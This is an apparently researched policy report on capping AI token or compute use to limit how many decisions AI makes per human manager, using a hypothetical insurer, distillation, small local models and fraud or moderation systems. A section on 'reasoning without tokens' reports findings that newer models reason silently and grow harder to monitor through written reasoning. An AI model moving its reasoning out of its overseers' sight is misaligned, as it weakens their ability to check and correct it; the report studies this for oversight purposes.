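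The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closer to measuring how much AI decides. It includes a question about whether AI "made recommendations that were adopted without significant modification". If managers nearly always answered yes, they might be approving the AI's choices by reflex, or they might be getting good advice. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the survey together with the defect rate, since a rise in both yes answers and defects would be a serious warning.

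They admit that many of the metrics would show automation only after it had happened. Companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention, and any cap would give them more reason to do so. They suggest confidential reports to governments for the most sensitive figures, including the distribution of compute, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

Companies have begun to publish some figures of this kind. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has released data on how its researchers use coding agents, how often the agents succeed and how often people have to intervene. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level at which its metrics would trigger limits.

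### Comparing tokens with delegated work

No company appears to have published both its token use and an estimate of delegated work over the same period. Meta's leaked token total covers 30 days, with no matching estimate of what the AI did. Anthropic has published estimates of AI-led work for February and August, but its compute data cover only one week and show how it divided compute between purposes. OpenAI's figures on interventions are closer to measuring oversight than how much work AI leads.

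A company testing the proxy would need to record how many tokens each team used and how many tasks AI led. If tokens per AI-led task were similar across teams and steady from month to month, a token count would be a reasonable guide to delegation. If one team used 2 million tokens per task and another 40 million, the same cap would allow the first team 20 times as many AI-led tasks. Comparing teams within a single month would be especially useful, because across months a change of model would be hard to separate from a change in how people worked.

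Outside evaluators could run this test. Anthropic plans to have several independent organisations monitor measures such as the share of AI-led work, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. But evaluators with access may not be able to publish the evidence they see. METR, an AI evaluation group, received non-public information from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

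Total token use might well count as such information. Tokens per AI-led task would reveal less, particularly if the evaluators published the ratio as an index starting at 100. If the index fell to 40 after a year, the same token cap would allow two and a half times as many AI-led tasks.

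## Falling compute per task

A cap on tokens or compute holds the number of decisions steady only while each decision uses the same amount. The compute needed for a given task seems to fall by a factor of about three a year, and tokens per task have both risen and fallen. Prices fall faster than compute per task and are much easier to look up, so a regulator who used prices to adjust a compute cap would probably lower it too much.

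### Price, energy and compute

Epoch AI publishes the best-known series on prices. It measured how quickly the price of matching older models' scores fell on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on the GPQA-Diamond science questions at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 per cent at 12 cents per million tokens, about 1/310 of GPT-4's price. Epoch's fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-4's score falling 40-fold a year, and its trends for other scores range from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, which end in early 2025, and Epoch was less sure that those would last. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

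The original series uses prices per token, so it misses any change in how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead priced whole tests, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. With prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted the equation

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × log(performance) + β₂ × time

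where β₂ is the rate at which the price changes for a given performance. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the price of reaching a given score fell by 5 to 10 times a year.

Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To estimate the margins, Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open-weight ones, which sell at close to cost because any company may run them. They also adjusted for a 30 per cent annual fall in hardware costs. The table shows the factors for GPQA-Diamond and for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. In each column, the first number is roughly the product of the last three.

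| Annual factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The price fell more than twice as fast on AIME, but the part due to algorithms was almost the same. The algorithmic part is the closest thing to a measurement of the fall in FLOP per task. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval for GPQA-Diamond of 1.5 to 6.8. It may also be too high, because it includes savings from keeping chips busier, which lower the price of a task but not its FLOP count. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, there was so little data that the interval included no progress.

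*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the GPQA estimate half the weight in a pooled measure of AI efficiency and finds that it roughly agrees with estimates from training. Ruiloba Portilla reports that the dollar cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a bundle of several tests, fell much faster, by a factor of 73 a year. Nobody seems to have split that fall into changes in compute, hardware and margins.

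According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. This figure includes idle machines and data centre overheads, so Google could have reduced it by leaving fewer machines idle, with no change in FLOP per prompt. It also tracks the median prompt, whatever people asked, while the price studies hold the score fixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an experimental study that adjusted for hardware and found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025. They call this similar to their own estimate, but it comes to only about 1.8 times a year.

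### Where the savings come from

Developers can cut the FLOP per token by using fewer active parameters, either through a mixture of experts or a smaller model. Ruiloba Portilla notes that developers now train models that are smaller, and on more text, than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheap to run. By one estimate quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability*, cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A cap on inference compute could therefore push more models over the training-compute thresholds in existing laws.

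Other savings don't change the FLOP count. Lowering numerical precision, for example from 16 bits to 8 or even 4, saves memory and time. With batching, the chip produces tokens for many users at once, so it fetches the model's parameters from memory only once for the whole group. Different serving software can also get materially different numbers of tokens from the same model, chips and electricity, according to *Token Economics* (Storment, 2026), an article for the FinOps Foundation, which promotes methods of managing technology spending.

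The table shows how each kind of saving affects the two counts. When a count falls, the insurer can fit more claims under the cap.

| Saving | Token count per claim | FLOP count per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters | Same | Falls |
| Lower precision | Same | Same, unless the rules convert between precisions |
| Batching | Same | Same |
| Caching of repeated text | Falls only if cached tokens don't count | Falls |
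| Shorter reasoning | Falls | Falls |

A regulator who estimated compute from chip-hours, without correcting for how busy the chips were, would also mistake batching for a fall in FLOP.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer shortens the model's reasoning and trims the files until a claim takes 10,000 tokens instead of 50,000. Each manager's allowance then rises from 2,000 claims a day to 10,000 under either cap. If the insurer also moves to a model with a tenth of the active parameters, a claim takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The token cap still allows 10,000 claims a day per manager, but the FLOP cap now allows 100,000, or one every 0.29 seconds over an eight-hour day.

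An insurer with 40,000 claims a day does not need an allowance of 2 million, but it could cut its managers from twenty to four under the token cap, or to one under the FLOP cap. The AI would decide as many claims as before, with fewer people responsible for its decisions.

### How fast a cap would have to shrink

Let N be the number of decisions the regulator wants to allow per manager, c the compute per decision at the start, and g the factor by which compute per decision falls each year. After t years, the cap should be

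N × c ÷ gᵗ

With N at 2,000 claims and c at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the cap starts at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The table uses Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA-Diamond estimate and both ends of its confidence interval.

| Annual fall in compute per claim | Cap after one year, as a share of the original | Time for the cap to halve | Claims per manager per day after three years if the cap stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times | 65 per cent | 19 months | 7,300 |
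| 3.22 times | 31 per cent | 7 months | 67,000 |
| 6.75 times | 15 per cent | 4 months | 615,000 |

At the middle rate, the regulator would have to lower the cap by about 9 per cent every month. If it mistakenly used Epoch's figure for the fall in price, 13-fold a year, it would tighten the rule, cutting each manager to about 495 claims a day after one year.

Company budgets have the same problem, since they are usually set in dollars. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Uber now limits AI spending to $1,500 per employee a month. If prices for the same quality fall 13-fold in a year, that budget will buy 13 times as much AI work by the end of the year.

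A token cap needs to be adjusted at a different rate from a compute cap, because using fewer active parameters reduces the compute per token but not the number of tokens. The evidence on tokens per task conflicts. Korinek and McKelvey found that models' answers to benchmark questions became 2.2 times as long each year. On that trend, a regulator would have to more than double a token cap every year to allow the same number of answers.

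Some models now need far fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises an example from Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a newer model scored 27 per cent with about 5 million tokens, nearly 90 per cent fewer than another model had needed for the same score eight months earlier. At that pace, tokens per task would fall about 30-fold in a year, but a single comparison on one test doesn't establish a trend.

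### Why total use still rises

All these rates describe a fixed level of performance, but many customers move to better models. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model had the best score at the time, and it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They attribute this to the fact that a small improvement at the top can take much more inference. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the new best model costs ten times as much to run as the previous one. When they held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast.

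In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Denain responds to Toby Ord's concern about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers. Ord argues that it helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs, so the customer pays for the gain with every use. Denain finds the framing useful but answers that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast and that the data behind Ord's argument are limited.

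They could both be right about different customers. An insurer satisfied with last year's model could settle the same claims with less compute each year. If it always bought the newest model, and compute per claim tripled every year, a fixed FLOP cap would cut each manager's allowance from 2,000 claims to 667 after one year and 222 after two. The same cap could therefore become far too loose for one insurer and far too tight for its competitor.

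Across the economy, use has grown faster than prices have fallen. Rogelberg reports estimates from the consultancy Bain that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number used grew by 450 per cent. Companies were therefore using 5.5 times as many tokens and paying about 2.75 times as much. The economist Torsten Slok compares this to the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient.

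The growth in tokens doesn't show how much the number of AI decisions grew. Bain's analysts give several reasons for the growth in tokens, including upgrades to newer models, more tokens per query and more ambitious tasks. If tokens per decision had tripled over that year, for example, 5.5 times as many tokens would mean only 1.8 times as many decisions. Storment reports that reasoning and agent systems use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an equivalent chat. He also reports that AT&T went from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day after it introduced systems of several agents. Those agents may have taken over new decisions or used more tokens to make the ones AI was already making.

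### The same task, different token counts

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much token use varies when the task stays the same. They ran eight leading models in the same agent software, four times each on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Most of the agents' tokens were input, and much of it was repeated text.

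When the same model repeated the same problem, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times its lowest. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) confirms in separate experiments that most tokens are input and that token use varies widely between runs of the same task.

For a claims department, most of this variation would average out. If the tokens used on each claim vary randomly, with a standard deviation of half the average, then the standard deviation of the daily total over 2,000 independent claims is 0.5 ÷ √2,000, or about 1 per cent of the total. With the same variation per project, a manager whose agents handled four large projects a day would see a standard deviation of 25 per cent, and could go over the cap one day and stay well under it the next while delegating the same amount.

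Token use differs between models even when averaged over many problems. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so it wasn't a result of some models getting further on hard problems. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) also cites a finding that the cost of each completed feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs that used the same model. Two companies could therefore delegate identical work and consistently report very different totals.

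The agents' token counts were also a weak indicator of how demanding the work was. Professional developers had estimated how long each problem would take a person, and their estimates correlated modestly with the agents' token use (Kendall's τ of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 11 per cent of the problems rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. The runs that used the most tokens were no more accurate than those that used a moderate number, and they often reread and re-edited the same files. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved. Under a cap, an agent that got stuck could use up its manager's allowance without deciding anything.

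Companies can reduce some of this waste without harming the results. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that describing a task more carefully can substantially lower an agent's token use in some cases. However, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* describes an experiment in which removing 38.4 per cent of the tokens that tools sent back to an agent raised the bill by 6.8 per cent, because the agent took extra steps to look for the missing information.

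A cap might also encourage companies to drop useful checks. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* cites an analysis which found that code review used 59.4 per cent of the tokens in ChatDev, a system in which several AI agents write software together. If a second model checked the insurer's claims and used the same share of tokens, removing that check would let each manager answer for almost two and a half times as many claims under the same cap.

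### Reasoning without tokens

Token counts miss any reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and newer models can do more of this unwritten reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked this in its pre-release tests of leading models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

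In one of the tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes. Safety researchers had already said in September that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

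OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture also help. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as companies build more intelligent systems.

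An ordinary model does no extra hidden computation when it reasons silently. If it solves a problem in ten tokens instead of 10,000, its FLOP count falls along with its token count, so a cap on either would allow more decisions. The manager would also have less written reasoning to read when checking a claim.

A looped model passes each token through the same block of its network several times. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that such a model could, in principle, replace much of its written reasoning with extra loops. One written token can then represent many steps of calculation. This may be hard for models to learn from ordinary training, which rewards them only for predicting the visible tokens.

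Small working examples exist. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that improves on reasoning tests when it runs up to 50 loops. At 50 loops, it uses as much compute as a model with 50 billion parameters, so a regulator who applied the usual rule of two FLOP per parameter would underestimate its compute by a factor of about 14. The extra loops also take time and memory, which makes many such designs impractical on small devices.

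If the insurer switched to a looped model that needed 10,000 tokens per claim but five times as much compute per token, each claim would still take 10¹⁶ FLOP. The FLOP cap would still allow 2,000 claims per manager, but the token cap would allow 10,000 claims.

### Ways to adjust the cap

Lawmakers have already had to plan for compute thresholds that go out of date. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. A yearly review would be too slow for a cap on inference, because a manager's allowance of 2,000 claims, growing 3.22-fold a year, would reach about 6,400 before the first review was due.

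A regulator could instead publish a schedule of reductions in advance. Companies would know what to expect, but the regulator would have to guess the rate, and its errors would compound. If the regulator assumed a rate of 3.22 and the true rate was between 1.54 and 6.75, each manager could be responsible for anywhere from 460 to 8,800 claims a day after two years.

A schedule would also penalize any company that didn't upgrade its AI. If the insurer kept its original system for a year, its allowance would fall to about 620 claims per manager, and it would need 65 managers to settle the 40,000 claims that 20 used to handle. Most insurers would presumably upgrade their AI before hiring 45 people. But many would find that a new model didn't deliver the expected saving. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their data, rather than just the best value at each date, the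 price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year, more slowly than the cost of hardware.

Quality-adjusted tokens would avoid a fixed schedule by giving each model a weight. If a new model needed a fifth as many tokens as an older one to reach the same test score, each of its tokens would count as five. The insurer that cut its claims to 10,000 tokens each by switching to that model would return to 2,000 claims per manager. The study by Bai and colleagues gives this approach some support, because the models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the problems they all solved and on those they all failed. A model's relative token use may therefore be stable enough to measure, at least within one kind of work.

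The weights might not apply to other work, though. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of the highest GPQA-Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of the lowest by a factor of 1.7. Weights based on difficult science questions could be badly wrong for claims about cracked windscreens. They would also leave out savings from the software around the model, including any from shortening the claimants' files.

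A better method would use the insurer's own past claims. The regulator could keep one open-weight model as a fixed reference, run it and the insurer's current system on the same sample of, say, 1,000 claims, and compare their average tokens per claim. If the reference model used 50,000 tokens per claim and the insurer's system used 10,000, the regulator would divide the insurer's token cap by five. The regulator could also use hardware records to compare FLOP, which would include the extra computation in looped models.

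The test would have to be frequent because compute per claim falls 3.22-fold a year. The number of claims a FLOP cap allows would grow by about 10 per cent between monthly tests, but would more than triple between yearly ones. The insurer would also gain from making its system look wasteful during the test, since a higher average would mean a higher cap. To prevent this, the regulator could sample ordinary days without warning and compare the results with the model provider's bills. It could then divide the provider's monthly token count by the measured average and check the result against the number of claims the insurer reported settling.

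## Distilled models and small models run on local machines

A company can keep making the same number of AI decisions while its metered token use falls almost to zero. For example, it can distill a large model by using it for a few days to produce examples, training a small model on them, and running the small model on its own machines. Many other automated decisions, such as blocking a card payment, don't need a language model.

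### How distillation works

Developers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. The company first gathers inputs typical of the job, such as old insurance claims, and has the teacher answer each one, usually with its reasoning. Staff or software discard the bad answers. The student normally has some general training already. The training software goes through the remaining examples one token at a time, adjusting the student's parameters to make the teacher's next token more likely. Finally, the company tests the student on cases that weren't among the examples.

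The teacher model produces the training data once, however many decisions the student model later makes. A former Alibaba engineer described this as the attraction for Chinese developers short of computing power, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. The number of examples can be small. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

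Suppose the insurer has its large model settle 100,000 old claims to produce training examples for the student. At 50,000 tokens each, the claims take 5 billion tokens, as many as its twenty managers are allowed to use in two and a half days. The student has one billion parameters and uses 2,000 tokens per claim. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so one pass through all the examples takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 6 per cent of one manager's daily compute cap. The student then settles each new claim with 4 × 10¹² FLOP instead of the large model's 10¹⁶, a 2,500-fold reduction. In about two and a half days, the insurer saves as much compute as distillation used.

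The student model couldn't read a whole claim file in 2,000 tokens. Ordinary software would have to extract the main facts first, and the student would have to learn the policy rules during training instead of reading them each time. This is more realistic for windscreen claims than for house fire claims.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

In the best-known example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with six smaller models distilled from it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe using R1 to produce 800,000 training samples and training existing open-weight Qwen and Llama models on them. The table gives the percentage of problems that R1 and four of the distilled models solved in mathematics (AIME 2024), science (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

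| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | not disclosed | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

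The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did much worse on the science questions and programming. A distilled model can therefore be very good at the kind of work in its training examples and poor at other work. That may be enough for an insurer that only needs the model to settle claims.

Distilling R1 saves less compute per token than the models' sizes suggest. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while the students use all of theirs. The 32B student therefore needs only about 14 per cent less compute per token than R1, and the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, needs almost twice as much as R1. The 32B student mainly saves memory, which determines whether a model fits on one machine. The 1.5B student needs only about one twenty-fifth of R1's compute per token.

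A small model can also partly make up for its weakness by trying repeatedly. When the 7B student attempted each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 83.3 per cent, more than R1 scored with one attempt. If each attempt were as long as R1's, this would take 64 times as many tokens as R1's single attempt but only about 12 times as much compute, so a token cap would discourage repeated attempts more than a FLOP cap would.

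Guo and colleagues also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32B model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled model of the same size. They conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that progress beyond existing limits may still need larger models and more reinforcement learning.

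### The dispute over distilling American models

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call this distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy.

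According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accuse Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and say that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They describe fraudulent accounts, and resellers that remove the data identifying a customer. Some prompts allegedly asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning that the provider hides. The advisory also says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it doesn't say that the government directed them.

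A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne. The US agencies accept that distillation is legitimate and useful in AI research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but they object to extracting restricted capabilities from American companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

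People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Just Security, Brookings says distillation may partly explain the progress. DeepSeek's experiment shows that distillation can greatly improve a small model, but the teacher was DeepSeek's own model, so the experiment can't show how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

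For a token cap, the amounts matter more than the dispute. The insurer's 5 billion tokens are on the same scale as what Z.AI allegedly took, but they would look like a few days of ordinary claims, so a provider couldn't tell from the token count alone that an insurer was building its own replacement model. The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that any ordinary customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers. If that customer were an insurer, those answers would harm the people making claims.

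### Small models in late 2026

The insurer might not need to distil anything, because companies now give away small models that score close to much larger ones. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

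The testing firm behind that index also ranks open-weight models of 4 to 40 billion parameters by a newer measure of general ability, the Progress Index. The table uses scores as of November from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The last column is calculated assuming a claim still takes 50,000 tokens, so only the compute per token changes. For the insurer's original model, the figure is 2,000 claims.

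| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Progress Index | Claims per manager per day, FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 306 | 6,100 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 303 | 7,400 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 billion | 4 billion | 281 | 50,000 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 263 | 28,600 |

Two newer models have since overtaken these, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. One is Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B. On 4 December, Local Model Watch reported its release in *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026). The model has three billion active parameters (the "A3B" in its name), so it needs about 6 billion FLOP per token, one thirty-third of what the insurer's model uses.

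The other is Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 26 billion parameters, runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory and has a licence that allows commercial use. It is a looped model, so its parameter count alone doesn't show how much compute it uses.

Epoch AI estimates that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, match the best performance available anywhere within 6 to 12 months. In its data, a South Korean model with 32 billion parameters scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after o1 scored 75. The estimate is from August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and there seems to be no later one for consumer hardware. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI puts the average lag behind the best models since January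 2026 at four months.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the real delay may be longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expected a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to fit on one gaming card in roughly 18 months. By August, Qwen3.8 27B was within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index. Either progress was much faster than Osman expected, or the index doesn't measure some abilities that the larger model still has.

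### Claims on the insurer's own server

The distilled model has one billion active parameters and uses 2,000 tokens per claim. With this model, the token cap lets each manager be responsible for 50,000 claims a day, while the FLOP cap allows five million, or about 174 a second over an eight-hour day. The insurer's 40,000 daily claims would fit within one manager's allowance under either cap, and would use less than 1 per cent of the FLOP allowance.

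The regulator might also underestimate the compute. The rule of two FLOP per parameter leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives the fuller formula:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × attention width × tokens so far

where N is the number of parameters. For a student with 16 layers and an attention width of 2,048, the second term adds only about 3 per cent on average over a 2,000-token claim. If the same student read the full 50,000-token file, it would add about 80 per cent. The rule of thumb is therefore least reliable for a small model that reads long documents.

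This hardly matters if nobody sees the figures. The 40,000 claims would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a day, which is less than 1 per cent of what one H100 chip could do at peak speed in eight hours. A single server could handle them, and no provider would bill the insurer. The provider's records would show 5 billion tokens while the insurer was preparing its examples and none afterwards, so an inspector might conclude that the company had stopped using AI. Aguirre's rule would add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but it wouldn't make anyone measure the compute used for the daily claims.

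Battelle Media's *Who Controls the Tokens?* describes how companies in the 1950s rented time on mainframes from service bureaus, which metered each client's use. Metering became less common as companies bought their own computers, then returned decades later with cloud services. The essay leaves open whether AI use will also move from metered services to companies' own machines. If it does, a cap based on providers' bills would cover less of the economy each year, and the regulator would need records from the insurer itself.

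### Automated decisions that use no tokens

Companies automated decisions on a large scale long before they had language models. Visa said in 2019 that its fraud system had scored more than 127 billion card transactions in 2018, or around 350 million a day, taking about a millisecond for each. The card's bank receives the score, and the bank's software can refuse the payment before anyone looks at it.

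Facebook's engineers reported in 2018 that the company's systems made more than 200 trillion predictions a day for tasks such as ranking posts and advertisements. The number of decisions was much smaller, since a program may score hundreds of advertisements to choose one.

Content moderation has the best public records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from the smallest, to give a reason whenever they remove or restrict a user's post, and to send a record of the decision to a public database. In a 2023 analysis, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. People made some of these decisions, and each record has a field for whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. The database omits posts that the software checked and left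 alone, so it covers only part of what the software decides.

Companies rarely publish how much compute a decision of this kind uses, so the table uses invented but plausible programs to show the scale. The fraud program has 1,000 decision trees, each of which applies six yes-or-no tests to a payment. The advertising program scores 500 advertisements with a 5-million-parameter network, and the moderation program processes a 50-token comment with a 100-million-parameter network.

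| Decision | FLOP per decision | Decisions per manager per day, FLOP cap | Decisions per manager per day, token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or block a card payment | 7,000 | 2.9 quadrillion | no limit |
| Choose an advertisement | 5 billion | 4 billion | no limit |
| Keep or remove a comment | 10 billion | 2 billion | 2 million if the cap counts tokens read, otherwise no limit |
| Settle a claim, distilled model | 4 trillion | 5 million | 50,000 |
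| Settle a claim, original model | 10 quadrillion | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A token cap leaves out the first two rows because those programs have no tokens to count. A FLOP cap covers them in theory but would never limit them. Scoring all of Visa's 350 million daily payments at 7,000 operations each would take about as much compute as 12 tokens from the insurer's original model. Visa's real system is probably much larger than 1,000 decision trees, but even if it used a thousand times as much compute, a day's scoring would still take less compute than a single insurance claim.

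The moderation database avoids this problem because it counts decisions instead of computation. A platform must file a record of each removal, whether a person, a simple filter or a large language model chose it. The method works where a decision has a clear legal form, such as a removal, a refusal or a dismissal.

### Whether the important decisions stay with large models

A defender of compute caps could accept all of this but argue that card payments and windscreens aren't the main worry. The hardest and widest-ranging choices, such as how to restructure a company, would still go to the largest models, so a cap would cover the AI decisions that most need watching.

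Some evidence supports this. Guo and colleagues found that R1 used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, though this covers only one model on one kind of work. Commercial use also supports it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. These models are too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

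A company might also divide its work this way. Suppose the insurer's distilled model settles 95 per cent of claims and passes the 5 per cent where its confidence is lowest to the large model. The large model then handles 2,000 claims a day and uses 100 million tokens, which equals one manager's cap. The provider's meter would miss the other 38,000 claims but would give a fair count of the difficult ones, provided the small model's confidence is low on difficult claims. If it refused a valid claim with high confidence, that claim would never reach the large model or the meter.

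Small models can soon handle the difficult cases too, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that small models answering without long reasoning could match the scores of the leading reasoning models from less than a year earlier. One of them, Qwen3.5 27B, scored only five points lower without reasoning and used a quarter of the tokens. According to Faisal, Inkling 2 Mini, which runs on a laptop, beats Qwen3.8 27B on coding tests at about a sixth of the cost per task. If a regulator set a compute cap to cover the work that only large models could do this year, much of that work might run on local machines by the end of next year.

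These are test scores, and it is hard to find good evidence of which decisions companies give to small models. Battelle Media cites a report that cheap Chinese models account for 41 per cent of open-model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. But download counts don't show whether a model is used to settle thousands of claims or never used at all. Local use also leaves no bill, so the fewest records exist for the work that a defender of compute caps needs to know about.

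Difficulty is also a poor guide to importance. Denying a claim for cancer treatment may be easy if the policy plainly excludes it, and may take a model fewer tokens than a dispute over a scratched bumper. A bank's fraud program can block a card and leave its owner stranded abroad using only a few thousand operations. Large models don't use most of their compute on important decisions either. Programming made up more than half of the tokens in OpenRouter's data by the end of 2025, and a large model could use fewer tokens to advise a company on whether to close a factory than to fix a software bug.

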